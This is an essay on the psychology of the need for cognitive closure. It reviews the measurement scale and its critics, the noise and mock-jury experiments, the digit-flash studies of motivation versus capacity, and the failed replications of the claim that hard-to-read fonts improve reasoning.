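# The Need for Closure: Defensive Termination and Productive Uncertainty in Decision Making

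## The need for closure: what the theory says and how the need is measured

In social psychology, the need for closure is the desire for any definite answer to a question rather than confusion and ambiguity. Arie Kruglanski, a psychologist at the University of Maryland, developed the concept from the early 1980s onwards to explain why people sometimes settle a question before they have enough evidence and then resist reopening it. The concept is unrelated to "cognitive closure" in the philosophy of mind, the thesis that humans can never understand some problems, perhaps including consciousness.

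Suppose someone has to choose between two forty-page health insurance policies. One has the lower premium and the other the lower deductible, and the insurers define their exclusions so differently that the documents are hard to compare line by line. After an hour, the reader has a rough idea that the first policy costs less in a healthy year. Another evening of reading might overturn that idea or confirm it. Eventually the reader stops and signs, perhaps because the choice looked clear enough given the money at stake, or because the reading had become so tiresome that any answer was a relief.

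The two endings look alike from the outside. "Defensive termination" describes the one that comes from tiredness, where someone stops working on a question to escape the discomfort or effort of continuing, although the evidence and the stakes do not justify stopping. "Productive uncertainty" means keeping a question open while doing something that could change or improve the answer, such as phoning the insurer about an exclusion. Both are descriptive labels, not established terms in Kruglanski's theory.

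### Why some closing is necessary

The theory grew out of Kruglanski's earlier work on what he calls lay epistemics, an account of how ordinary people come to know things. On this account, everyone forms knowledge roughly as a scientist does, by generating hypotheses and testing them. The insurance buyer hypothesizes that the first policy is cheaper, works out what else would have to be true (such as low charges for doctor visits), and looks for the relevant clause.

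That procedure has no set stopping point, because there is always another clause to check and another hypothesis to consider, such as a move to a different city, a new prescription, or a child. In *The Psychology of Closed Mindedness*, Kruglanski (2004) argues that people could continue such a search indefinitely, but their time is finite and they have to act. If they stopped at random, aware of everything they had left out, their judgments would be too shaky to act on. They avoid this problem by closing their minds for a while, feeling that they know and need not deliberate further. People can often reopen the question when the bad consequences of closing it become obvious.

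Closing early is not a mistake in itself, because every judgment requires someone to stop looking for more information. Kruglanski nonetheless devotes most of his book to the harm that closed-mindedness does, partly because the harm is serious and partly because the failures of a natural process show well how it works. This emphasis matters when reading the literature, because experimenters in the field have also mostly looked for cases where closing goes wrong.

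### Costs and benefits

According to Kruglanski, the need for closure grows with the perceived benefits of having an answer and the perceived drawbacks of lacking one. The wish to avoid closure grows with the perceived benefits of staying undecided and the perceived drawbacks of committing oneself.

A deadline raises the need, because an answer lets a person act in time. So does a situation that demands a judgment, or a family that admires people with firm opinions. Having an answer also ends the work of finding one, so anything that makes that work unpleasant should raise the need too. Kruglanski lists background noise, a dull task, fatigue and alcohol. The insurance policies belong on this list, because their content and layout make every further page unpleasant to read.

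People tend to put off closure when they must answer for their decisions, fear a costly error, or enjoy the problem. Kruglanski's example of enjoyment is a statistical consultant who responds to a simple question with a long and loving analysis. Sometimes people avoid closure because every available answer is dangerous, as when two friends quarrel and a third would rather not work out who is right. But when an answer comes from a source they trust completely, such as a parent or a guru, people who fear error have a reason to accept it at once.

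The rule treats a deadline, a tedious text and a glass of whisky as versions of the same thing, which Kruglanski concedes is a strong assumption. Roets (2007), in *The need for closure concept disclosed*, a doctoral thesis from Ghent University, points out that the conditions experimenters use to raise the need also reduce the capacity to think, a problem Kruglanski's own group had recognised. A tired reader who puts the policy down may want to stop or may no longer be able to follow it, and the behaviour looks the same. Anyone who claims that effort works through motivation has to account for this loss of capacity.

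Kruglanski places the need on a continuum from a strong desire for closure to a strong desire to avoid it. Both people and cultures differ along this continuum. He cites sociological work on traditional Java, where people consider plain speech rude, and on Somali political talk, in which speakers value ambiguity. He predicts that someone who dreads commitment will be content while the evidence is unclear and will show little interest in clarifying it. Such a person will search energetically only when the evidence begins to favor a conclusion, in the hope of undermining it. A strong desire to avoid closure is therefore not the same as open-mindedness, and an undecided person can be as unreceptive to information as a dogmatic one.

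Kruglanski assumes that the need for closure works outside awareness, so a person with a high need who stops early and a person with a low need who goes on for weeks both feel they considered about the right amount of information. If he is right, asking people whether they thought long enough will not reveal much.

### Wanting any answer and wanting a particular one

Kruglanski distinguishes the need for *nonspecific* closure, which any clear answer would satisfy, from the need for *specific* closure, the wish for one particular answer. An insurance buyer with a nonspecific need wants to know which policy is better and does not mind which it is. If the buyer has already told the family that the cheap policy is fine, the need is specific, because the buyer now wants that to be the answer. Each need has an opposite. A person may want to avoid reaching any conclusion, or to avoid a particular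 one, such as that their current policy excludes an illness they already have.

The handbook chapter *Motivated thinking* makes much the same distinction between directional outcomes (believing oneself intelligent, or a friend kind) and nondirectional ones. But it counts two quite different aims as nondirectional: reaching the most accurate conclusion possible, and making a clear and concise decision. The buyer who wants accuracy and the buyer who wants to be finished are both impartial between the policies, but the first is more likely to keep reading past page twelve.

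Wanting a specific answer has its own effect on how people search for evidence. Kruglanski cites experiments by Ditto and Lopez (1992), in which people stopped examining the evidence sooner when the early results suited them and continued longer when the results did not. He also describes work by Sinclair and Kunda (1996), who gave participants a sham test of leadership ability and then a video in which a "manager in training" praised or criticised their performance. In one study the manager was a white man or a white woman, and in another a white man or a black man. After criticism, participants rated the woman and the black man as less competent evaluators than the white man. They did not do so after praise, and neither did detached observers who watched the same tape. Participants seem to have used a stereotype when it supported the conclusion they wanted.

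This makes it hard to infer a motive from a short search. A buyer who stops after ten minutes because the cheap policy looks good may have no particular need for closure, and might well have read on for hours if the expensive one had looked better. To show a nonspecific need, a researcher has to show that people stop early whatever the answer is.

### Seizing and freezing

Kruglanski and Webster (1996), in *Motivated closing of the mind*, derive the effects of the need for closure from two tendencies. The urgency tendency is the inclination to reach closure as soon as possible, which leads to *seizing*, or quickly taking up an early answer. The permanence tendency is the inclination to keep closure for as long as possible, which leads to *freezing*, or holding on to an answer already reached. Both have the same root, since a person who finds it unpleasant to lack an answer will want to end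 that state quickly and prevent its return.

Seizing gives way to freezing at a moment that Kruglanski and Webster call crystallization, when a tentative guess becomes something the person treats as fact. Before this moment, a person with a strong need for closure eagerly seeks information and is easily influenced, since any hint might supply the missing answer. Afterwards, the same person resists persuasion. Kruglanski observes that the need therefore does not lead directly to a closed mind, and that people high in it can be obedient followers on new matters while being obstinate on old ones. How they respond depends largely on whether they have an informational base, that is, enough prior information on the question to form a definite opinion. For example, an insurance buyer who knows nothing about the subject may sign whatever a confident salesman recommends, but the salesman will not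 persuade the same buyer if he already has a firm view.

In an experiment that Kruglanski reports, Vermeir, Van Kenhove and Hendrickx (2002) tried to identify when crystallization occurred. Participants repeatedly chose a brand of detergent or margarine in a simulated shop. Crystallization was dated to the point from which a participant applied one rule, such as choosing the lowest price, to every remaining choice. Participants low in the need for closure were less likely to reach that point. Those high in the need looked up more product information before it than after, while those low in the need showed no such change. The result fits the theory well, though the choices had very low stakes.

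There is more and better evidence on freezing than on seizing. People with a high need for closure rely on first impressions and on whatever comes easily to mind, which are both effects of freezing. Roets points out that several experiments meant to show seizing asked participants for a provisional judgment before measuring how they handled new information. By then participants had an opinion to protect, so the experiments may have partly measured freezing. He recommends tasks that people begin without a hypothesis.

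### The 1994 scale

A noisy room or a deadline can temporarily raise a person's need for closure, but people also differ in how much of it they usually have. *Individual differences in need for cognitive closure* (Webster and Kruglanski, 1994) introduced a questionnaire to measure these differences. Respondents rate how much they agree with 42 statements, which are grouped into five facets.

| Facet | A statement from the scale |
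|---|---|
| Preference for order | "I enjoy having a clear and structured mode of life" |
| Preference for predictability | "I dislike unpredictable situations" |
| Decisiveness | "I usually see the one best solution very quickly" (when facing a problem) |
| Discomfort with ambiguity | "I don't like situations that are uncertain" |
| Closed-mindedness | "I do not usually consult many different opinions before forming my own view" |

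Webster and Kruglanski regarded the five facets as expressions of a single underlying need, so a person's score is the average over all the items. To test the scale, they compared accounting students with art students, expecting the two groups to differ, and their scores did. They also checked it against related personality measures and found that high scorers behaved like people whom experimenters had put under pressure to reach closure. Roets later gave a Dutch translation to two samples of about 400 students each. Cronbach's alpha, the usual index of how strongly the items in a set correlate, was .85 in one sample and .82 in the other, which is good for a personality questionnaire.

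### The dispute over the scale

In a 1997 critique of the scale, the psychologists Neuberg, Judice and West reported that its items correlated weakly with one another and that some facets did not correlate positively. They also found the scale hard to tell apart from the Personal Need for Structure scale, a questionnaire that Neuberg had published with a colleague four years earlier. Their statistics favoured two dimensions over one, with four of the facets forming a general preference for structure and decisiveness forming a separate dimension. They proposed that decisiveness was the seizing tendency and preference for structure was the freezing tendency.

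Kruglanski, Nadir Atash and colleagues (1997), in *Psychological Theory Testing Versus Psychometric Nay-Saying*, rejected the criticism and dismissed the proposed link to seizing and freezing as speculation. Webster and Kruglanski had never meant the facets to separate the two tendencies. But the statistical problem persisted in new samples. Mannetti, Pierro and colleagues (2002), in *A cross-cultural study of the need for cognitive closure scale*, compared the scale's structure in Croatia, Italy, the Netherlands and the United States. Kossowska, Van Hiel and colleagues (2002), in *The Need for Cognitive Closure Scale*, did the same with more than 1,600 Polish, Flemish, Korean and American respondents. In Roets's summary of these studies, models with one dimension and with two fitted about equally well, yet decisiveness kept separating from the other facets and often correlated negatively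 with them. This is a serious fault in a scale that adds the facets together, because a person who craves order and certainty loses points on the total for being indecisive.

Mannetti and colleagues suspected that the wording was to blame. Someone who agrees that they usually see the best solution very quickly is reporting an ability, but the theory concerns a desire. A person can want a quick answer and still be bad at finding one, for example when choosing from a menu.

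Roets and his supervisor, Alain Van Hiel, tested this. They wrote six new decisiveness items about wanting a fast answer, such as "I would rather make a decision quickly than sleep over it", and compared them with the seven old ones. In one study, 164 criminology students filled in both sets and a questionnaire on their ability to reach clear, structured conclusions, then did three tasks designed to measure seizing. In the first, they estimated odds that nobody could work out in their head, such as the chance of drawing a red sock from a mixed drawer, so a quick response meant a willingness to guess. In the second, they could flash a digit on a screen for 30 milliseconds at a time, as often as they liked, before naming it. The third consisted of verbal analogies, some of which had no correct option.

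The old decisiveness items correlated at .56 with self-reported ability, and the new ones at .11, which was not distinguishable from zero. Once Roets controlled for ability, the old items did not reliably improve the prediction of seizing. The new items explained a further 5% of the variation, which is small but shows that they measured something other than ability.

A second experiment, with 39 students, varied the motive directly. The students judged how much they liked a person described by a single trait while holding a string of letters in memory. The instructions made the judgment the important task on some trials and the memory test on others. High scorers on the new items judged faster than low scorers when the judgment was the important task, but the difference disappeared when the memory test was, because everyone hurried through the judgment to get to the test. The pattern was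 the same with four letters as with eight, which suggests that an overloaded memory did not cause it. Scores on the old items did not show this pattern.

Finally, Roets replaced the old items in the scale with the new ones and repeated the statistical analysis that had started the dispute, with 834 students. In the original scale, about a quarter of all pairs of items had correlated negatively. The replacement cut this to 16% in one sample and 12% in the other, and a model with a single need behind all five facets now fitted better than a two-dimensional model. This largely settles the argument about decisiveness. Neuberg and his co-authors were right that the facet did not belong with the others, but the cause was badly chosen questions, so Kruglanski was right that the misfit was not evidence about seizing. In 2009 Kruglanski and three co-authors described the revised 41-item version as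 an improvement.

### What the revised scales measure

Forty-one questions are still a lot to ask, and many researchers had been using only eight, fourteen or twenty-six of them without saying which. In *Item selection and validation of a brief, 15-item version*, Roets and Van Hiel offered a standard short form. They pooled the answers of 1,584 people aged 16 to 86, extracted the component that best summarised all the items, and kept the three items from each facet most closely tied to it. Scores on the short form correlate at .95 with scores on the full one. Alpha is .87 for the short form and .90 for the full one. Among 93 people who answered twice, a month apart, the two sets of scores correlated at .79 on the short form and .87 on the full one. All the respondents had filled in the full questionnaire, so the .95 partly reflects the same answers counted twice. Roets and Van Hiel called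 for a test of the fifteen items on their own.

The single component explains only 23.1% of the variance in answers to the full scale and 36.7% in the short one. The full scale can still have an alpha of .90 because it has 41 items. For *k* items with an average correlation of *r*, alpha is approximately *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Roets found a typical correlation of just .16 between items of the revised scale, which gives an alpha of .89 for 41 items. A high alpha here means that the total score is stable, not that the items all measure one thing.

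The item loadings also make the scale harder to use for studying how people search for information. The items most closely tied to the common component concern routine and surprise. Enjoying a structured mode of life has a loading (its correlation with the component) of .77, and disliking unpredictable situations has one of .74. The items about weighing alternatives come closest to describing an open search and an unfrozen mind, but they are almost unrelated to the component. Considering as many different opinions as possible has a loading of −.06 after reverse scoring, and being eager to hear another opinion after making up one's mind has one of −.05. In his own analyses, Roets found that the scale's statistics improved when he dropped the closed-mindedness facet. A high score is therefore decent evidence that someone likes an orderly life, but much weaker evidence that they will stop searching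 for information early.

The criticism that the scale is redundant also still holds. In Roets and Van Hiel's data, it correlates at .80 with a measure of the need for cognitive structure. That measure is not the questionnaire Neuberg had in mind, but it covers similar content. The full scale's correlation with need for cognition, the enjoyment of effortful thinking, is a modest −.29, so wanting an answer and disliking thought are separate traits.

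Silva-Alegria (2025) examined the structure of a subset of the questionnaire's items with a newer form of factor analysis and concluded that the subset needs more evidence of validity. Given the open questions about the questionnaire, experiments that raise the need and record what people do are stronger evidence than correlations with questionnaire scores, provided that the experimenters can tell a loss of motivation from a loss of capacity.

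### The argument to be tested

Kruglanski also predicts that people who look at less evidence because they want closure will feel more certain. Doubt comes largely from rival explanations, and people in a hurry to close produce fewer of them. The buyer who never thought to ask about treatment abroad, for example, doesn't worry about it. Roets cites early experiments by Kruglanski and his collaborators in which people under a high need for closure processed less information and generated fewer competing hypotheses, yet could still be more confident in their judgments.

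If that holds, the way people talk about a decision might show how they reached it. The argument for this has five premises, the first three of which come from Kruglanski's theory. The last two extend the theory by inferring a person's motive from their words. That inference is uncertain, because people also sound sure when they know the answer and tentative when they are being polite.

1. Taxing information, which takes real effort to process because of its content or the conditions in which a person meets it, makes continued thinking costly.
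2. That cost raises the need for closure.
3. The need for closure shortens the search for information and raises confidence in the answer.
4. Sure wording ("clearly", "definitely", "so that's that") may therefore reflect a wish to stop.
5. Exploratory wording, which keeps alternatives in play through hedges, conditionals, reasons and real questions, may reflect continued thought.

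## Does taxing information make people close early? The noise experiments

To test the first two premises, an experimenter has to make thinking harder for some people than for others, give everyone the same evidence, and see who reaches a conclusion first.

To raise people's need for closure, experimenters have mostly used noise, fatigue, dull tasks, time pressure and alcohol. According to Kruglanski, all of these except time pressure work by making thought unpleasant. Noise interferes with reading, while in a dull task the material itself is tedious. Fatigue leaves a reader with less energy, and alcohol limits the capacity for systematic thought, so careful reasoning becomes a strain.

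A deadline, by contrast, makes an answer valuable even when the reading is enjoyable. Studies that use deadlines therefore provide little evidence about taxing information, although Kossowska, Bukowski and Czarnek (2014), in *Two routes to closure*, describe time pressure as the most straightforward way to raise the need. They also list effects that researchers have attributed to a high need for closure, whether it came from the situation or from temperament: people rely on first impressions, fall back on stereotypes and let an arbitrary number pull their estimates towards it. In each case they seem to use little information, or only what reached them first.

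Noise is a better test than a deadline because participants aren't told to hurry. The main noise experiments also varied whether participants had enough information to form an opinion, which makes it possible to distinguish seizing from freezing.

### The mock jury

In *Motivated resistance and openness to persuasion in the presence or absence of prior information*, Kruglanski, Webster and Klem (1993) asked students to act as jurors. Each student read a summary of a legal case and discussed the verdict with a partner who took the other side. The researchers recorded how sure the students were and how far their opinions moved.

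The summary came in two versions. The complete version included a legal analysis that pointed towards a verdict, so students who read it could start the discussion with a definite opinion. The incomplete version left the analysis out. In the theory's terms, only the complete version gave students an informational base.

The first experiment relied on differences between people. Each pair had one partner high in the need for closure and one low, and in 17 of 22 pairs the discussion ended with the high-need partner's view. If neither partner had an advantage, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in sixty experiments. Freezing would explain the result, since a person who holds on to a view tends to win against one who is willing to reconsider. But people high in the need may also argue more forcefully, and the result doesn't show whether unpleasant conditions raise the need.

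In the second experiment, the researchers ran a noisy computer printer while some of the 74 students worked. Among students with the complete summary, those who heard the printer were more confident of their verdict, averaging 3.00 against 2.08 for those who worked in quiet. Both groups had read the same case and legal analysis. The partners then tried to change the students' minds, and the average shift in opinion was as follows.

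| Case summary | Noise | Quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1.48 | 3.04 |
| Incomplete | 4.64 | 3.23 |

In quiet, students moved about three points whichever summary they had read. In noise, students with the complete summary moved half as far as their counterparts in quiet, while students with the incomplete one moved further than anyone else.

This crossover rules out two simple explanations of the printer noise's effect. If the noise made people irritable and stubborn, they should have moved less whichever summary they had read. If it made them so eager to leave that they gave in, they should have moved more with both. A wish for a settled answer predicts the actual pattern, because the fastest way for jurors to get one is to keep their verdict if they already have one (freezing) and to take their partner's if they don't (seizing).

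The result also partly addresses the earlier complaint that experiments on seizing tend to give people an opinion to protect before the measurement starts. Students with the incomplete summary must have had some initial leaning, or there would have been no shift to measure. They gave it up more readily in noise than in quiet, whereas people protecting an opinion would have done the opposite.

### More confidence after less thought

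In the third experiment, 41 women listed their thoughts after the attempt to persuade them. As before, they worked in noise or in quiet and had a complete or an incomplete case. Those in noise listed an average of 3.89 relevant thoughts, against 6.70 in quiet, and a larger share of their thoughts was unrelated to the arguments. Yet among women with complete information, confidence averaged 3.13 in noise and 1.69 in quiet. Noise made no difference to confidence among those with incomplete information.

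The women who reported fewer thoughts about the case were surer of the verdict, though one would normally expect more thought to make people surer. Kruglanski's explanation was that people who want closure think of fewer rival answers. He and Ofra Mayseless had tested this several years earlier in *What makes you so sure?* (1987), using the term "need for structure" for much the same motive. In one experiment, people had to recognise an object, and the researchers counted their alternative guesses. People with a high need for structure generated fewer alternatives than people with a low need, while people who were afraid of being wrong generated more. Across the experiments, people were more confident when their need for structure was high and less confident when they feared being wrong.

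New information also changed people's confidence more when their need for structure was high. They treated each new piece of evidence as more decisive, as if looking for the piece that would settle the matter, and were therefore not simply sure of themselves from the start.

In the jury results, noise seems to have made people surer only of an answer that the material had already offered, since it did not make women with the incomplete case more confident. On this account, an insurance buyer comparing policies next to a noisy building site would become more certain about the cheap one only after reading something that suggested it was better.

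The experiments also do not show that anyone was *too* confident. Judging overconfidence requires measuring calibration, the match between how sure people are and how often they are right, and a mock trial gives no good way to count right answers. The legal analysis pointed to a verdict, so the students who trusted it may have been sensible and the ones in the quiet room needlessly doubtful. Testing whether noise damages calibration would require questions with known answers.

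The women wrote their thought lists after hearing the other side, so the lists may describe how they reacted to their partner more than how they reached a verdict. Someone who has stopped listening will have few relevant thoughts to report, whatever she thought while reading the case. The jury study therefore does not directly show that having fewer rival ideas led to greater confidence, though this is plausible and the 1987 experiments support it.

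### How far the jury evidence goes

These experiments are small. Split among four conditions, 74 students make groups of eighteen or nineteen, and 41 women make groups of about ten. In a group of ten, two unusually talkative people can change the average number of thoughts considerably. The crossover in the second experiment is more convincing than any single comparison, because chance would have had to shift the two halves of the table in opposite directions, both as the theory predicted.

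The participants were also students acting as mock jurors. A wrong verdict hurt nobody, so they had little fear of making a serious mistake, which is the main thing that normally keeps people thinking. Printer noise might matter much less to someone about to send a defendant to prison, or to someone with a chronic illness choosing health insurance.

It is also unclear whether the noise raised the need for closure in particular. The researchers checked this by measuring the students' need for agreement, which is related but not the same. People can want to agree with a partner out of politeness, or because agreement ends the session, without caring whether the question has a definite answer. Politeness alone would not produce the crossover, since polite students with a complete summary should have given way too. But the argument's second premise, that unpleasant thinking leads to a desire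 for closure, rests on an indirect measure.

The printer experiments appear to have no published replication, and later studies of noise have mostly addressed other questions. In *Motivated Shield From Chronic Noise Environment*, Livi, Pica and colleagues (2018) surveyed 90 employees of a motor factory, who spent about seven hours a day in noise averaging 75 decibels, to see whether the need for closure protects people from noise. Greater sensitivity to noise went with lower job satisfaction among workers low in the need for closure, but not reliably among those high in it. The pattern was similar for the intention to quit and weaker for anxiety.

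Livi and colleagues suggest that a high need for closure helps people shut out distractions and concentrate on the task. If so, noise and the need are related in a more complicated way than the jury experiments imply, because the motive that noise is supposed to raise would also make noise easier to bear. But the factory study had no quiet comparison group and measured the need only once, with a questionnaire, so it cannot show whether noise raises the need or whether noisy workplaces lead people to settle questions early. In the earlier research it reviews, noise harmed performance in some studies but not in others, so a researcher cannot assume that any loud machine makes thinking harder.

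### Less willing or less able

A more serious objection is that noise takes up attention, so the students who heard the printer may have wanted to think just as much as before but been less able to.

Reduced capacity could explain several of the jury results. A student who has a verdict but cannot follow the partner's counterarguments has no reason to abandon it, while a student who has no verdict and cannot work one out may fall back on a simple rule, such as trusting whoever sounds knowledgeable. Reduced capacity would therefore produce the same crossover as a need for closure. It would also produce fewer relevant thoughts, more stray ones and, if the missing thoughts included objections, more confidence.

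In reply, Kruglanski, Webster and Klem argued from their measures of mood and arousal that the noise had not worked simply by upsetting or agitating people. They also pointed out that people who were high in the need for closure by temperament held their ground as people in a noisy room did, although no printer was interfering with their thinking. Kruglanski and Webster later argued more generally that limits on capacity are a highly unlikely explanation of scores on the questionnaire.

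We can learn little about capacity from the mood and arousal data, which address a different objection. Printer noise can stop a person from following an argument even when they are calm and in a reasonable mood. The personality data are better evidence because they show that a motive can produce the same behaviour without noise, but they don't show whether noise works through that motive.

### The digit experiments

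Roets, Van Hiel and colleagues (2008), in *Determinants of task performance and invested effort*, tried to separate the two explanations using Wright and Kirby's model of effort. In this model, as long as success seems possible, people work as hard as a task requires, up to a limit set by how much they care about succeeding. Once success seems impossible, their effort falls, however much they cared at the start.

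The two explanations make different predictions. If noise reduces motivation, it lowers *m*, so people in noise should reach their ceiling early and put in no extra effort as the task gets harder. If noise reduces capacity, it raises *d*, because the same task takes more work. People in noise should work harder than others on easy tasks and give up sooner on difficult ones.

Roets's thesis gives the fuller account of the experiments, which used a version of the flashed-digit task described earlier. The researchers measured how much information students gathered by counting the flashes they asked for. To make the task harder, the researchers shortened each flash from 50 milliseconds to 40, 30 and finally 20. People in trial runs had said the task was impossible at 20 milliseconds.

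In the first experiment, 75 students did the task with no noise or deadline, each at one level of difficulty. They asked for an average of 1.60 flashes at the easiest level, 1.67 at the next, 3.13 at the hard level and 2.17 at the impossible one. When they rated their own effort, the ratings also rose with difficulty and then fell. This is a problem for the simplest version of the argument, in which taxing information leads straight to early closing. Harder information made these students look for longer. They cut their search short only when there was little more to learn from another look, which is a reasonable time to stop. (Research on hard-to-read fonts, the subject of the next section, asks a similar question about text.)

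In the second experiment, 84 students went through all four levels in order. One group worked under a plain instruction. Another had to answer as fast as possible, with a reminder to speed up whenever they took more than five seconds. A third heard a dull 1000-hertz tone. The last group learned that the researchers would record their mistakes and sort the students into a "skilled" or a "weak and unskilled" group.

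Students given the plain instruction and students afraid of looking unskilled asked for more flashes at each harder level until the impossible one. Students who were hurrying or listening to the tone asked for roughly the same number however hard the digits became, as a low ceiling on effort predicts. If the tone had only reduced capacity, students who heard it should have asked for extra flashes at the easy levels to make up for it, but they asked for no more than the students in quiet.

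The accuracy figures, though, point to capacity. The table gives the percentage of digits that each group named correctly.

| Condition | Easy | Moderate | Hard | Impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 93 | 81 | 48 | 22 |
| Time pressure | 84 | 67 | 41 | 17 |
| Noise | 80 | 65 | 48 | 25 |
| Fear of error | 91 | 72 | 51 | 21 |

At the easiest level, students in noise asked for about as many flashes as students in quiet but made nearly three times as many mistakes. The tone seems to have made each flash less useful. An unwillingness to look again cannot easily explain the difference. At the hard and impossible levels the conditions hardly differed, presumably because everyone was doing badly. With six possible digits, guessing would be right 17% of the time.

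To see what motivation does on its own, Roets then compared students by personality. He split the 37 who had worked under the plain instruction at the middle score on the revised need for closure questionnaire. From the easy to the hard level, low scorers went from 2.43 flashes to 4.46, while high scorers went from 2.41 to 3.27. Like the students in noise, high scorers were reluctant to keep looking, but they were no less accurate than low scorers, whereas the students in noise had made extra mistakes.

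Roets and colleagues conclude that noise and time pressure make people both less willing to make an effort and less able to use the information they have. A high score on the questionnaire is associated only with the lower willingness.

Thirty-seven people split into two groups are too few to show that the need for closure has no effect on accuracy. The high scorers asked for somewhat more flashes as the digits got harder, though the increase was not statistically reliable. The plain condition had 37 of the 84 students, which left only about sixteen in each of the other three. Everyone also saw the difficulty levels in the same order, so the hardest digits came when people had been doing the task longest.

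The task also differs from most real decisions in how little people lost by stopping early. In the first experiment, students who asked for more flashes were no more accurate than those who asked for fewer, whereas an insurance buyer who stops early may miss an important clause. The digit experiments show that noise can reduce the search for information, but not that the people who searched less were wrong to stop.

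### Can pressure sharpen attention?

Kossowska and colleagues found a case where people under pressure to reach closure did no worse on a task that requires concentration. They should have done worse if the usual ways of raising the need for closure always reduced capacity. The study gave 111 students, nearly all of them women, the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of the ink a word is printed in and ignore the word itself. Almost everyone is slower when the two conflict, as when "red" is printed in blue, and the size of the delay shows how well a person can suppress the distraction.

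The researchers hurried some students with a time limit and others by telling them that intelligent people respond quickly and without deep analysis. They told comparison groups to take care. The mismatched words delayed the hurried students by an average of 123 milliseconds and the comparison groups by 166. The hurried students were no less accurate.

People who respond faster overall tend to show smaller delays, but that does not seem to be the whole explanation. In the groups with and without a time limit, the delay was about 14% of the normal response time for hurried students and 17% for careful ones. The evidence is still modest, because neither way of hurrying people reliably reduced the delay by itself, and the effect appeared only when the researchers combined the two. They also did not use noise, so the result cannot show that the printer noise left the jurors' capacity intact.

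It does show that pressure to finish need not make people worse at everything. A narrow focus may help with a simple task like ignoring a word, but it could make people miss an objection when they weigh a case, which requires taking in things that do not fit. An earlier study by Bukowski, von Hecker and Kossowska, which Kossowska and colleagues describe, found such a drawback when people had to reason about social relations. When they had a time limit and the decisive information arrived late, they tended to stop reasoning too soon and formed more mistaken pictures of who was related to whom. When the researchers instead told people that quick reasoning was valuable, the late arrival of information mattered less, and people relied more on whatever agreed with what they already believed.

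How an experimenter raises the need for closure therefore affects what the experiment can show. *Search for Expectancy-Inconsistent Information Reduces Uncertainty Better* gives the same caution about time pressure, which may make it impossible to separate motive from capacity if the experiment doesn't also measure people's usual need for closure. The caution also applies to printer noise. The best support for a motive comes from people who searched less in a quiet room, without distractions, because their need for closure was already high. When the conditions have worn people down, both explanations are probably true. Kossowska found in 2007 that people high in the need for closure were better than others at selective attention when they were fresh, and worse when they were tired.

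## Does hard-to-read information prompt more thought or less?

The printer noise and the flashing digits actually made people's tasks harder. Information can also feel hard to process when it is hardly any harder, such as an ordinary paragraph printed in pale grey script. Psychologists call this feeling disfluency. A tangled exclusion clause in an insurance policy produces it too, but the clause really does take more work to understand, whereas changing the font doesn't change the facts or the options. If people behave differently after reading the bad font, reduced mental capacity is a less likely reason than it was for people sitting next to a noisy printer.

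A hard-to-read font adds little work. Across four experiments combined in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015), people typically spent 53 seconds on three short maths problems in a hard-to-read font and 50 seconds in a normal one. But in *If It's Hard to Read, It's Hard to Do* (Song and Schwarz, 2008), people who read instructions for an activity in a difficult font expected it to take 83% longer in one study and 59% longer in another than those who read them in an easier font. They were also less willing to do it. According to Kruglanski, the need for closure depends on the burdens people perceive, so a font might raise the need even if it adds only three seconds of reading.

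Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues (2021) point out in *Metacognitive experiences as information* that every part of a judgment can feel easy or difficult, including seeing the words, understanding them, remembering related facts and making the choice. Someone who feels the difficulty may not know which part it comes from, and may think the decision is difficult because the font is unpleasant.

Researchers disagree about how people respond to hard-to-read information. If the insurance buyer's policies come in cramped grey type, the difficulty might make the buyer distrust first impressions and read more carefully. It might instead push the buyer towards a shortcut, such as picking the insurer with the familiar name, or lead the buyer to put the choice off. A need for closure predicts the shortcut but does not obviously predict the delay, because waiting leaves the buyer without an answer.

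### The alarm hypothesis

Adam Alter and three colleagues proposed in *Overcoming Intuition* (2007) that difficulty acts as an alarm that prompts more careful thought. Their best-known experiment used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of three maths problems that each bring a wrong answer to mind. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents. Ten cents seems the obvious answer, but then the bat alone would cost $1.10.

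Alter's group gave the test to 40 Princeton students, half of them in a normal font and half in a hard-to-read one. Students with the normal font solved an average of 1.90 of the three problems, and those with the hard-to-read font solved 2.45. If the font had no effect, a difference this large would occur about 3% of the time. The group proposed that students mistook the difficulty of reading for difficulty in the problems themselves, and so thought harder. In three more experiments, poor lettering or furrowing one's brow made people rely less on first impressions and on the superficial features of a message, and a hard-to-read font improved their performance on logic puzzles.

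The result was surprising and easy to describe, and it spread quickly. Daniel Kahneman and Malcolm Gladwell both repeated it in bestselling books.

Meyer and colleagues then pooled the original experiment with sixteen attempts to replicate it, thirteen of them new, with 7,367 people in total. On average, people solved 1.43 problems in the normal font and 1.42 in the hard-to-read font. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of the hard-to-read font ran from 0.06 fewer problems solved to 0.05 more, so any benefit is tiny. Of the seventeen experiments, only the original found a reliable improvement.

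Meyer and colleagues also traced the original result to a single problem, which asks how long 100 machines take to make 100 widgets if 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes. Sixteen of the twenty students with the hard font solved it, compared with four of the twenty with the normal font. The hard font did not help at all with the bat-and-ball problem. Four in twenty is very low for Princeton, where half of another 300 students solved the widget problem. If half of the students with the normal font had solved it, the original difference would not have been statistically significant, and Meyer and colleagues suspect that nobody would have tried to replicate it.

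Alter and two of his co-authors replied that extra thought can help only people who are able to solve the problems. This is reasonable in principle, and Meyer and colleagues tested it in several ways. In two experiments, they told people afterwards that the tempting answers were wrong and let them try again. With that hint, 2,145 people solved all three problems, so they had the ability. Before the hint, those people had averaged 2.46 correct answers in the normal font and 2.45 in the hard-to-read one.

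The effect did not replicate with logic puzzles either. Many Labs 2, a project that repeated well-known studies in many samples, gave people syllogisms in clear or unclear fonts. In these syllogisms, the believable answer conflicts with the logical one. FORRT's *Overcoming intuition*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the effect as *d* = −0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.01), where *d* is the difference between two groups in standard deviations. The original experiment found *d* = 0.64. According to Meyer and colleagues, Alter's group based that figure on two syllogisms and excluded four comparable ones that did not show the effect, on the grounds that they were too easy or too hard.

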